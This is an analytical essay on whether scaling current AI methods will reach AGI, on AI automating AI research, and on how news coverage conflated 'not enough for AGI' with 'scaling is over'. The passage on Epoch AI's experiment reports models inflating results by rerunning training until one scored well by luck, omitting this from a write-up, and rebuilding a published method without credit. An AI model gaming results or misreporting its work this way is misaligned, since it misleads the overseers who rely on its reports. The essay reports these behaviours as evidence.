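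Finally, the forecaster needed to know what the method could never do, however much compute or data it had. The five-word limit was part of the design, so anyone could have predicted some of the resulting mistakes without running an experiment. In chess, only experiments such as Belle's showed how far calculation could replace the judgement that programs seemed to lack. Before those experiments, it was reasonable to think that calculation couldn't replace judgement.

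In Papert's terms, the main barrier in chess was economic, and it fell as computers got faster. In Go and translation, researchers also needed better theory. But Papert admitted that nobody in 1968 could clearly state the differences between chess and checkers, let alone between chess and Go. By about 1990 people had learned enough to make a good forecast for chess, mostly from decades of building chess programs.

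### How far these cases apply to present systems

In *Scaling False Peaks* (2022), Kevlin Henney drew on AI's history to argue that scaling any approach works up to a point, after which a different approach is needed, just as a business can't reach the size of Amazon by using bigger spreadsheets. He was responding to Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, which had just introduced Gato, a single model that could play video games, hold conversations and control a robot. De Freitas had declared, "It's all about scale now!" Henney replied that scaling might lead only to a false summit, a lower point that looks like the top from below, with AGI still a long way off.

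He may be right about AGI, but the rule doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't specify where scaling stops working. Search also worked only up to a point in chess, since no computer can search the whole game, but that point was well above the world champion's level.

The original version of the first-step argument is also much weaker now, because the 1965 paper was mainly about programs that manipulate symbols according to logic, and today's neural networks come from a different tradition. An essay by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describes an early split between researchers who took the symbolic approach and researchers who wanted to model the brain and have machines learn from data.

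They also fit a suggestion from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which Dreyfus quoted with approval. Shannon thought that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer whose individual parts didn't carry out simple, easily described functions. The individual parts of a neural network are very hard to describe in terms of such functions. But a neural network runs as software on an ordinary digital computer, so the field needed a new method rather than the new type of machine Dreyfus believed it needed. People could easily make the same mistake about present systems by taking evidence against one training recipe as evidence against deep learning in general.

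The biggest difference is that present systems are far more general. Deep Blue's improvement at chess didn't help computers translate, whereas one model in 2026 can translate, write software and prove theorems. Dreyfus argued that intelligent activity falls into separate areas and that success in one is little evidence of success in the others. He put natural language in an area that he thought digital computers couldn't handle at all. Present models can handle it, and it is reasonable to expect today's methods to get further than any of the three older ones did.

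AGI is a broader goal than winning at chess. A chess program only has to win games, so it can make up for poor judgement in one kind of position by calculating better in another. An AI that is brilliant at mathematics but can't do most other jobs isn't AGI. Even in chess, Kasparov won the 1996 match by finding weaknesses that Deep Blue's speed couldn't make up for.

Progress toward AGI is also harder to predict than progress in chess was, because no rating scale includes both present systems and AGI. Nobody knows how far away AGI is or what it would cost to reach. Continual learning is a known gap in current methods. The gap comes from their design, as the five-word limit did in translation, and it may keep them from reaching AGI. But notes and longer contexts may make up for enough of it, as calculation made up for judgement in chess.

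Three cases are also too few to give a probability, especially since people remember them for their dramatic endings. They do show that the time needed to find a missing method varies greatly. Machine translation took about sixty years to get from mechanical dictionaries to neural networks, while Go programs took about three years to go from needing a large head start against professionals to beating one of the world's best players.

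## Whether today's systems can find the missing methods themselves

People had to find the better methods for Go and translation, but AI systems might help find the ones needed for AGI. The case for indirect sufficiency is that even if the present recipe can't reach AGI at any scale, it might produce AI systems good enough at research to discover what it lacks. AGI might then arrive only slightly later than if the recipe had been enough.

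The idea that today's systems could find the missing methods themselves depends on AI research being a much narrower job than everything AGI has to do. A researcher thinks of changes to a training method, writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results, but doesn't have to edit video or remember which supplier delivers late. A system could therefore lack some of the abilities AGI requires and still be good enough at research to work out how to add them. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* lists what someone has to believe to expect this soon. The most important beliefs are that AI research consists largely of tasks such as optimising software and testing training experiments, and that much of this work is software engineering.

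How long the missing method would delay AGI depends on how much AI speeds up the search for it. Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. That range would shrink to between six months and two years if AI made the relevant research ten times as fast, but only to about 3 to 12 years if AI made it 1.7 times as fast.

Sarma and colleagues describe the opposing view, that present systems may also be unable to invent their successors. If models generalise badly, they should do worst at finding a method unlike anything in their training, so they might need the missing method before they could find it. AI's mathematical discoveries show that present systems can produce original ideas when a computer can check the result. But checking a new learning method takes a training run, and somebody first has to decide what the method should improve.

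The evidence therefore has to be about whether today's systems can invent new methods, because speeding up or tuning an existing method doesn't add what it lacks. The line between invention and tuning isn't sharp, though. Genewein and colleagues say that past gains in algorithmic efficiency came mostly from many small changes, with few breakthroughs like the transformer. If continual learning needs only more small changes, tuning might be enough to achieve it.

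### Faster work within a recipe

The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and so far they have been right.

One example is autoresearch, a project by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy. An AI agent repeatedly changes the code that trains a small language model and tests whether the score improves. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists some of the successful changes, including new settings for the training algorithm and different random starting values, which can raise the score by luck without improving the method. Karpathy called the adjustments "real" but said they weren't ground-breaking research yet, and he found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

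OpenAI measured its own agents' performance in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs models for users.

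That is fast improvement at engineering, but a task of a few hours is only a small part of a research project, and somebody still has to choose the project. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. OpenAI's 46 per cent is a success rate on tasks of one length that people gave to agents, so it doesn't show that AI is close to automating half of all AI research.

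### Attempts to invent something new

Epoch AI tested invention more directly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new technique for improving a model after pre-training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

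On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention its repeats in its write-up. A company using such agents would have to check every claimed discovery, which would reduce the benefit of having many agents.

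Newer models did better, probably because their training data included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. No model matched the original result, even with the answer available, so the models had trouble both thinking of a new idea and carrying it out.

SDPO changes only one stage of training, so models that can't match an invention of that size are unlikely to find a whole new way of learning. But SDPO is a published success, and most people who try to invent a technique probably don't find one as good on a given attempt. A company could also run the search a thousand times and would need only one success, provided it could tell that success from the runs with inflated results.

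Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent worked on one paper's questions and had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The human authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

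The agents did all the engineering without human help. They also proposed research directions much like the ones the human authors had taken, but rejected them on the basis of small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents were bad at judging which ideas deserved more work. This was a bigger problem than a shortage of ideas, since one paper got its best mark, 3 out of 4, for originality.

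This is the best evidence that AI can be good at engineering without being good at invention, but it rests on two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on self-improvement, which could have influenced the work. Their co-authors also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on early conclusions. A reader suggested that some failures, such as poor time management, might come from the software around the model, but Kirgis and colleagues had repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and nearly all the same failures appeared.

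December's leading models are newer than the models that had to work without the answer in either experiment. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Kapoor and Narayanan use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain why one remaining weakness could matter so much. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole project goes

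1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose people would need ten years to find a missing method, half of it spent building and testing and the other half working out what to try. If AI did the building and testing a hundred times as fast, the search would still take just over five years.

Faster testing can sometimes replace judgement, although that example assumes it can't. An agent that can run a hundred times as many experiments can succeed with worse guesses, much as chess programs made up for poor judgement by calculating. This would work best if the missing ability had a cheap and reliable test. A test of whether a model learns over six months in a job would be slow and expensive.

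### Whether AI is speeding up Anthropic

AI could also be speeding up research in ways that these experiments miss. To find out, METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

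According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index of model capabilities and found that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

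Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers, so outsiders can't tell whether AI contributed new ideas or only better engineering. Even a true doubling on well-specified tasks wouldn't show that anyone was closer to a system that learns on the job.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, drew much stronger conclusions from METR's report. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028,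 which would more than meet the definition of AGI used here.

Their main premise is that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it used to be because of AI. METR's two figures give about that number if AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The same calculation gives only 1.3 with METR's all-developer estimate of 1.4, and 2.4 with 3, the highest figure METR said wouldn't surprise it.

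Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the premise into a date. One extends the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments, and gives July or September 2027. Their fuller model, which also includes the effect of automation on later progress, gives a median date of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration. Extending the speed-up that researchers report in their own work gives mid-2028. The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because several rely on the same recent acceleration at Anthropic.

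The forecast is also new and has changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly moved and that they felt somewhat more confident. At the time, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Revising a forecast after such a surprise is reasonable, but it also shows that their model had missed something important, and they say they haven't reached strong conclusions about what.

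The weakest step in the argument for indirect sufficiency is the extrapolation of research taste, which is very close to what the agents lacked in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. If taste improves smoothly along with engineering, AI systems may soon be able to find a missing method. But METR's evidence mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and faster progress on those doesn't show that taste is improving at the same rate.

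The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. On 1 December, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed an Ars Technica report that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and introduced a two-week wait for AI self-improvement. If a longer pause made the forecast fail, we wouldn't know whether AI could have found the missing methods.

### Naam's objections

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) expects very rapid progress but doubts that self-improvement will run away. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Even if AI did all the research, each further gain would still be harder to get than the last.

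In a simplified version of this argument, each improvement in AI leads, through better research, to a further improvement r times as large, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r) times the original improvement. If r is 1 or more, the process keeps going by itself. A loop five to ten times too weak to sustain itself has an r of 0.1 to 0.2, so self-improvement adds only 11 to 25 per cent to the progress that would have happened anyway.

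Naam wrote this in September, arguing in part that nobody could see signs of acceleration. METR's report has since weakened that argument. In the simplified version, a steady 1.7-fold speed-up corresponds to an r of about 0.4, which is well above Naam's estimate but still too low for a runaway. The comparison is rough, and r could rise as agents improve.

Naam's evidence about diminishing returns still stands. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that OpenAI's use of tokens per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship is a power law, ten times the tokens yields about 25 per cent more experiments. One likely reason is that experiments need chips, which extra agents don't supply. The count also doesn't show whether the experiments were better chosen, so it measures activity more than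 invention. Naam adds that, by Anthropic's own account, stronger AI has been key to keeping up the present pace. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need AI's help just to avoid slowing down.

Naam also argues that running many agents at once solves more problems sooner but helps much less with harder ones. The strongest example against him is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, because many people credit it to a large swarm of agents. He leaves open whether swarms can produce the conceptual breakthroughs that self-improvement might require.

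Even if Naam is right about all of this, indirect sufficiency could still be true, because it doesn't require a runaway, superintelligence, or a self-sustaining loop. AI systems that made research only modestly faster could find a way for models to keep learning on the job, and that might be enough for AGI even if every later improvement came slowly.

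## Why public debate runs the two claims together

Most people hear about these arguments through news reports, where "scaling won't be enough for AGI" easily turns into "scaling is over". Sutskever's November 2025 interview was being reported this way within days, as a survey of AI researchers had been that spring.

### Sutskever's supposed retreat

The Decoder covered the interview on 26 November. It wrote in the summary at the top of the article that adding compute and data "no longer guarantees progress", but further down it wrote that more resources no longer guarantee "qualitative leaps". Someone who expected steady improvement without leaps could accept the second statement but would object to the summary, which is the part a hurried reader sees. When Sutskever posted his clarification on X two days later, The Decoder added an update in which he "walks back his comments about the end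 of scaling".

Sutskever never says in Patel's transcript that improvement will end. His later post makes the same main point as his earlier remark that present methods would peter out yet keep improving.

But his wording made the misreading easy. He divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years, and said that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Patel's title for the episode described the move from one age to the other, and anyone who saw only the title could reasonably conclude that scaling had stopped working. Sutskever used "age" to mean a period in which nearly every company pursued the same idea. Such a period can end because researchers turn to other ideas, even while the old one still brings gains.

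Patel also asked Sutskever about a future in which the other companies' approach "stalls out", and he used the phrase in his answer without objecting to it. Patel's question had defined stalling as earning no more than the low hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, so they were talking about sales. Three days after the interview came out, Sutskever wrote that progress would not stall, which looks like a reversal if one hasn't read the question. He deserves a fair share of the blame for the confusion, but "walks back" is still the wrong description, because he had not changed his view.

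### What the AAAI survey asked

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field, written by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). The association also surveyed its wider community and received 475 responses. The panel reported that 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The panel took this as a sign of doubt about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient.

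That result concerns only the sufficiency claim. Respondents would have answered "unlikely" whether they expected progress to stop within a year or to continue for twenty more years without reaching AGI. Marcus and Sutskever would presumably both have given that answer.

Several outlets reported something broader. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, in Futurism, said the billions were going into "a dead end". The headline of Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* was more specific about what the models wouldn't reach. But the article connected the survey to model releases that "appear to stagnate", and reported that most respondents believed the companies had reached a dead end that money wouldn't get them out of. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*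 said the researchers had concluded that the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way.

Other journalists were more accurate. A Fortune (2025) story with reporting by the news agency AFP kept to the finding that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* added that researchers held these doubts "even as the technology continues advancing". The other headlines lost this distinction between continued progress and reaching AGI.

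The Decoder's headline narrowed the question to language models, and so did Live Science. AAAI had asked about current AI approaches in general. The narrower version isn't false, since anyone who doubts all current approaches also doubts language models. But a reader could take it as support for some other existing method, when the respondents doubted that scaling up any existing method would be enough.

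Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the report, made both claims to journalists. Landymore quotes him as telling New Scientist that it had become obvious about a year earlier that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense had plateaued". That claim is about whether scaling still brings improvement, and the qualification "in the conventional sense" is easily lost in a headline. He gave Live Science a separate argument about whether scaling is enough to reach AGI. He said that present systems are large feedforward circuits, in which signals pass in one direction from input to output. He thinks such circuits represent many concepts badly, so they need to be enormous and still have gaps. His example was that ordinary players can easily beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. If Russell is right about circuits, the gaps could persist through any number of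 improvements, whereas a plateau would mean that the improvements themselves were running out. Neither point supports the other, but they appeared together in print, next to a survey result that concerned only one of them.

### How much the 76 per cent is worth

The survey is decent evidence that many researchers doubted the sufficiency claim in early 2025, but the figure probably rests on fewer people than the reports implied. Respondents chose which topics to answer. According to AAAI, 31 per cent answered the questions on AI with a physical body, and slightly over 55 per cent answered those on reasoning. If the share who answered the AGI questions fell in that range, the 76 per cent is a share of about 150 to 260 people rather than 475.

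The same problem affects another number from the report. The Decoder wrote that over 60 per cent of researchers thought human-like reasoning would need a large symbolic component. The figure is 61.8 per cent of those who answered the reasoning questions, about 160 people or a third of everyone surveyed.

A random sample of 150 would still be large enough to establish a majority, with a margin of error of about seven points either way, but this sample was self-selected. About 67 per cent of all respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a corporate research lab, and roughly a fifth were students. The survey also predates nearly all the systems and results of 2026, so it can't show what the same people think now.

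### RAND's two labels

Even careful writers can merge the two claims, as Sarma and colleagues do in their RAND report. They first distinguish clearly between whether scaling will keep delivering gains and "whether the trajectory is pointed at the right destination". They then treat both questions as a single "capability crux", because both concern the distance between present systems and AGI, and name only two positions on it.

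| Will scaling keep improving systems? | Is it enough for AGI? | Label in RAND's discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Continuation and sufficiency" |
| Yes | No | None of its own |
| No | Yes, in principle | None of its own |
| No | No | "Plateau and insufficiency" |

Sarma and colleagues use the label "plateau and insufficiency" for everyone who thinks scaling isn't enough to reach AGI, including researchers who expect a few well-chosen innovations to close the gap. Sutskever would also fall under this label, although he thinks progress won't plateau. They also put the coming shortage of human text under it, although the shortage supports only the claim that progress will plateau.

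The mixed view does turn up a few pages later. In a table of positions, Sarma and colleagues describe a "paradigm shift advocate (nearer end)" who believes that scaling continues but that targeted changes in design are necessary, and who expects AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. That fits Sutskever fairly well, since his 5 to 20 years run from 2030 to 2045. They also acknowledge that individual experts often hold hybrid views. So the report has a place for the combination, but a reader who stops at the two labels won't find it. (Large language models did most of the drafting under the researchers' direction, so the pairing may just reflect how people usually write about the subject.)

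### One word for several recipes

Sutskever offered one explanation for the confusion. He told Patel that the word "scaling" shows how language affects thought, because a whole industry took its direction from that one word. It first meant scaling up pre-training and later covered other methods too.

Coverage of the survey shows how much the debate depends on what people call scaling. Many people would call reasoning models a form of scaling, but Landymore presents their method as one of the cheaper alternatives to it, and Live Science mentions the models as a sign that progress hasn't stopped. If reasoning models count as scaling, both articles contain evidence against their own headlines.

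Both also treat DeepSeek as a blow to scaling. The Chinese company had matched leading American models at what it reported was a small fraction of the cost. That was bad news for companies that had overpaid, but it isn't evidence that larger training runs bring no further gain. If a new method does for $10 million what used to take $100 million, spending $100 million on it should produce a better model, as long as the method still improves with scale.

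### AGI as the measure of all progress

Landymore is unusually open about how he gets from the survey to the headline. He writes that since AI developers all claim AGI as their end goal, "it's safe to say that scaling is widely seen as a dead end". This follows only if progress short of the goal is worthless. By the same reasoning, a drug that extends patients' lives by five years would be a dead end if its maker had set out to find a cure.

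The companies have encouraged people to judge them this way. Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects in late 2024 that OpenAI had "backed itself into a corner with its messaging" because its talk of AGI being close led people to expect a better ChatGPT, the form of AI they already knew. Lambert thought OpenAI was building a system that would use the next model as one part among several, alongside agents that operate a computer or carry out errands on the web. The larger project could then be on course even if the model was only a modest improvement, but people waiting for AGI to appear in a chat window would not see that progress.

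### Each release as a verdict

That expectation leads people to treat every new model as a test of whether the sceptics were right. In spring 2025, Live Science cited the fact that GPT-5 had not appeared as one sign of trouble. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and commentators argued over whether it was good enough to save the case for scaling, as they had over GPT-4.5.

One release is little evidence about sufficiency, because Sarma and colleagues are right that both sides expect further gains. Suppose someone gives the sufficiency claim a 50 per cent chance, and thinks the next model has a 95 per cent chance of being clearly better if the claim is true and a 90 per cent chance if it is false. If the model is clearly better, they should raise their estimate to about 51 per cent. If it disappoints, they should lower it to 33 per cent. The numbers are invented, but whenever both sides expect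 success, a good release is almost no evidence that scaling will be enough. A bad one is some evidence against it, and a run of bad ones would be considerably more.

Most commentary gives a good release far more weight than that. Believers present it as a step towards AGI, and sceptics feel obliged to find fault with the model, although Sutskever's position is consistent with the model being good.

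### Who gains from the confusion

Companies that need money for computers benefit when people take steady improvement as a sign that AGI is near. Fortune quoted Sam Altman as writing that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view", and noted that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending on hardware and energy. Many researchers regard the claims as marketing spin, according to The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025).

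The spending can then look like independent support for the forecast. Sarma and colleagues put the annual investment of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta in AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion, and accept that this is some signal, since the companies are risking their own money. But the firms that invest the most are often the ones that predict AGI soonest, so the forecast and the spending reinforce each other. A company may also invest without believing the forecast, because falling behind a rival that turned out to be right would be disastrous. Russell says in Live Science that the companies have spent too much to admit a mistake and that "all they can do is double down".

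Rivals who sell an alternative to scaling benefit when people hear "not enough for AGI" as "finished". Sutskever told Patel that his company differs from others mainly in its technical approach. It had been raising money at a $32 billion valuation, and few investors would pay that much for a different approach if they thought the usual one would reach AGI. His company doesn't own the largest computers, so he also has reason to argue that new ideas don't need them. LeCun's company likewise depends on language models falling short.

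This doesn't mean that either man adopted his view for money. Both seem to have held their views before they had a commercial interest in them, or at least to have kept them when they had a good opportunity to drop them. LeCun told AFP in February 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", while he was still chief scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on scaling them. Sutskever turned down Meta's offer to buy his company.

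Academics have a stake as well. The AAAI panel notes that universities don't develop the leading models, because of the scale and cost, and asks whether this might be temporary and "scale will start to matter less". Most of the survey's respondents work in universities and would have more influence over the field if scale mattered less. Given their stake and Altman's need for data centres, there is reason to look for evidence beyond the survey votes and his blog.

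Nobody has shown that any of these people meant to blur the two claims. The confusion can persist anyway, because neither a laboratory nor its rivals lose anything when the public treats the claims as one.

### What an investor needs to know

Investors need to know whether the gains will be worth what they cost, and they can't tell that from either claim. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a cluster of chips that lasts five years. It needs $2 billion a year from the cluster, after running costs, to get its money back. A model could earn that by doing routine programming without ever becoming AGI, while an AGI might not earn it if three competitors reached the same level within months and all four companies cut their prices.

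Sutskever expects something like this even without AGI. He told Patel that the companies could have stupendous revenue but "maybe not profits", because they would have to work hard to differentiate themselves from one another. In his account of the industry so far, one company produces an advance, the others scramble to match it, and competition pushes the price down. Thomas Dietterich, another contributor to the AAAI report, told Live Science that big technological advances have often taken 10 to 20 years to show big returns and that the first batch of companies often fails. So early investors could lose their money even if the technology does everything its supporters promise.

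Lambert drew the same distinction in Interconnects, writing that scaling works but "that doesn't solve all the economic problems for AI". He argued that if users can't see the improvement, launching a larger model is a gamble for the company even when the scaling law has held perfectly.

The falls in AI shares in autumn 2026 illustrate doubts about returns. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 per cent in a day, to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Chip makers did worse, and their main share index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026).

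In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), Reuters attributed the fall in tech stocks to investors' worries about how companies would finance their AI spending, what it would return, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. None of these worries was that the models had stopped improving, and some of AI's most famous mathematical results came in those same two months.

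The falls therefore don't show that investors think scaling won't reach AGI, since investors weren't considering that question. Low share prices could still affect the outcome. If companies can't raise money for larger training runs, a recipe that would have reached AGI with another few hundred billion dollars may not get that funding, in which case practical sufficiency will fail. Sarma and colleagues describe this kind of feedback in general terms, saying that pessimistic forecasts can reduce investment and so slow the progress being forecast.

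### What a regulator and a forecaster need to know

A regulator mostly needs to know what the next systems will be able to do. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying safety and security measures to observed capabilities, such as whether AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. The continuation claim matters a good deal for that purpose, while AGI hardly matters. After March 2025, AI agents found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, and an attacker could have used such flaws whether or not the agents counted as AGI. An official who read that month that scaling was a dead end might have expected the systems of 2026 to be much like those already on sale.

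RAND's labels could lead to the same mistake. For people who believe that deep learning faces fundamental limits, Sarma and colleagues suggest concentrating on narrow AI and not preparing too much. For people who expect scaling to continue with some new ideas added, they suggest building capacity steadily and watching key indicators. An official who filed Sutskever under "plateau" could follow advice meant for people who disagree with Sutskever.

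The AAAI result is most useful to people forecasting AGI, because their forecasts depend on the sufficiency claim. But the 76 per cent figure is not about timing, although Fortune set it against Amodei's remark that AGI could come as early as 2026, as though respondents had been asked for a date. A respondent could consistently call scaling current approaches "unlikely" to succeed and still expect AGI by 2030 through a method that nobody had yet found.
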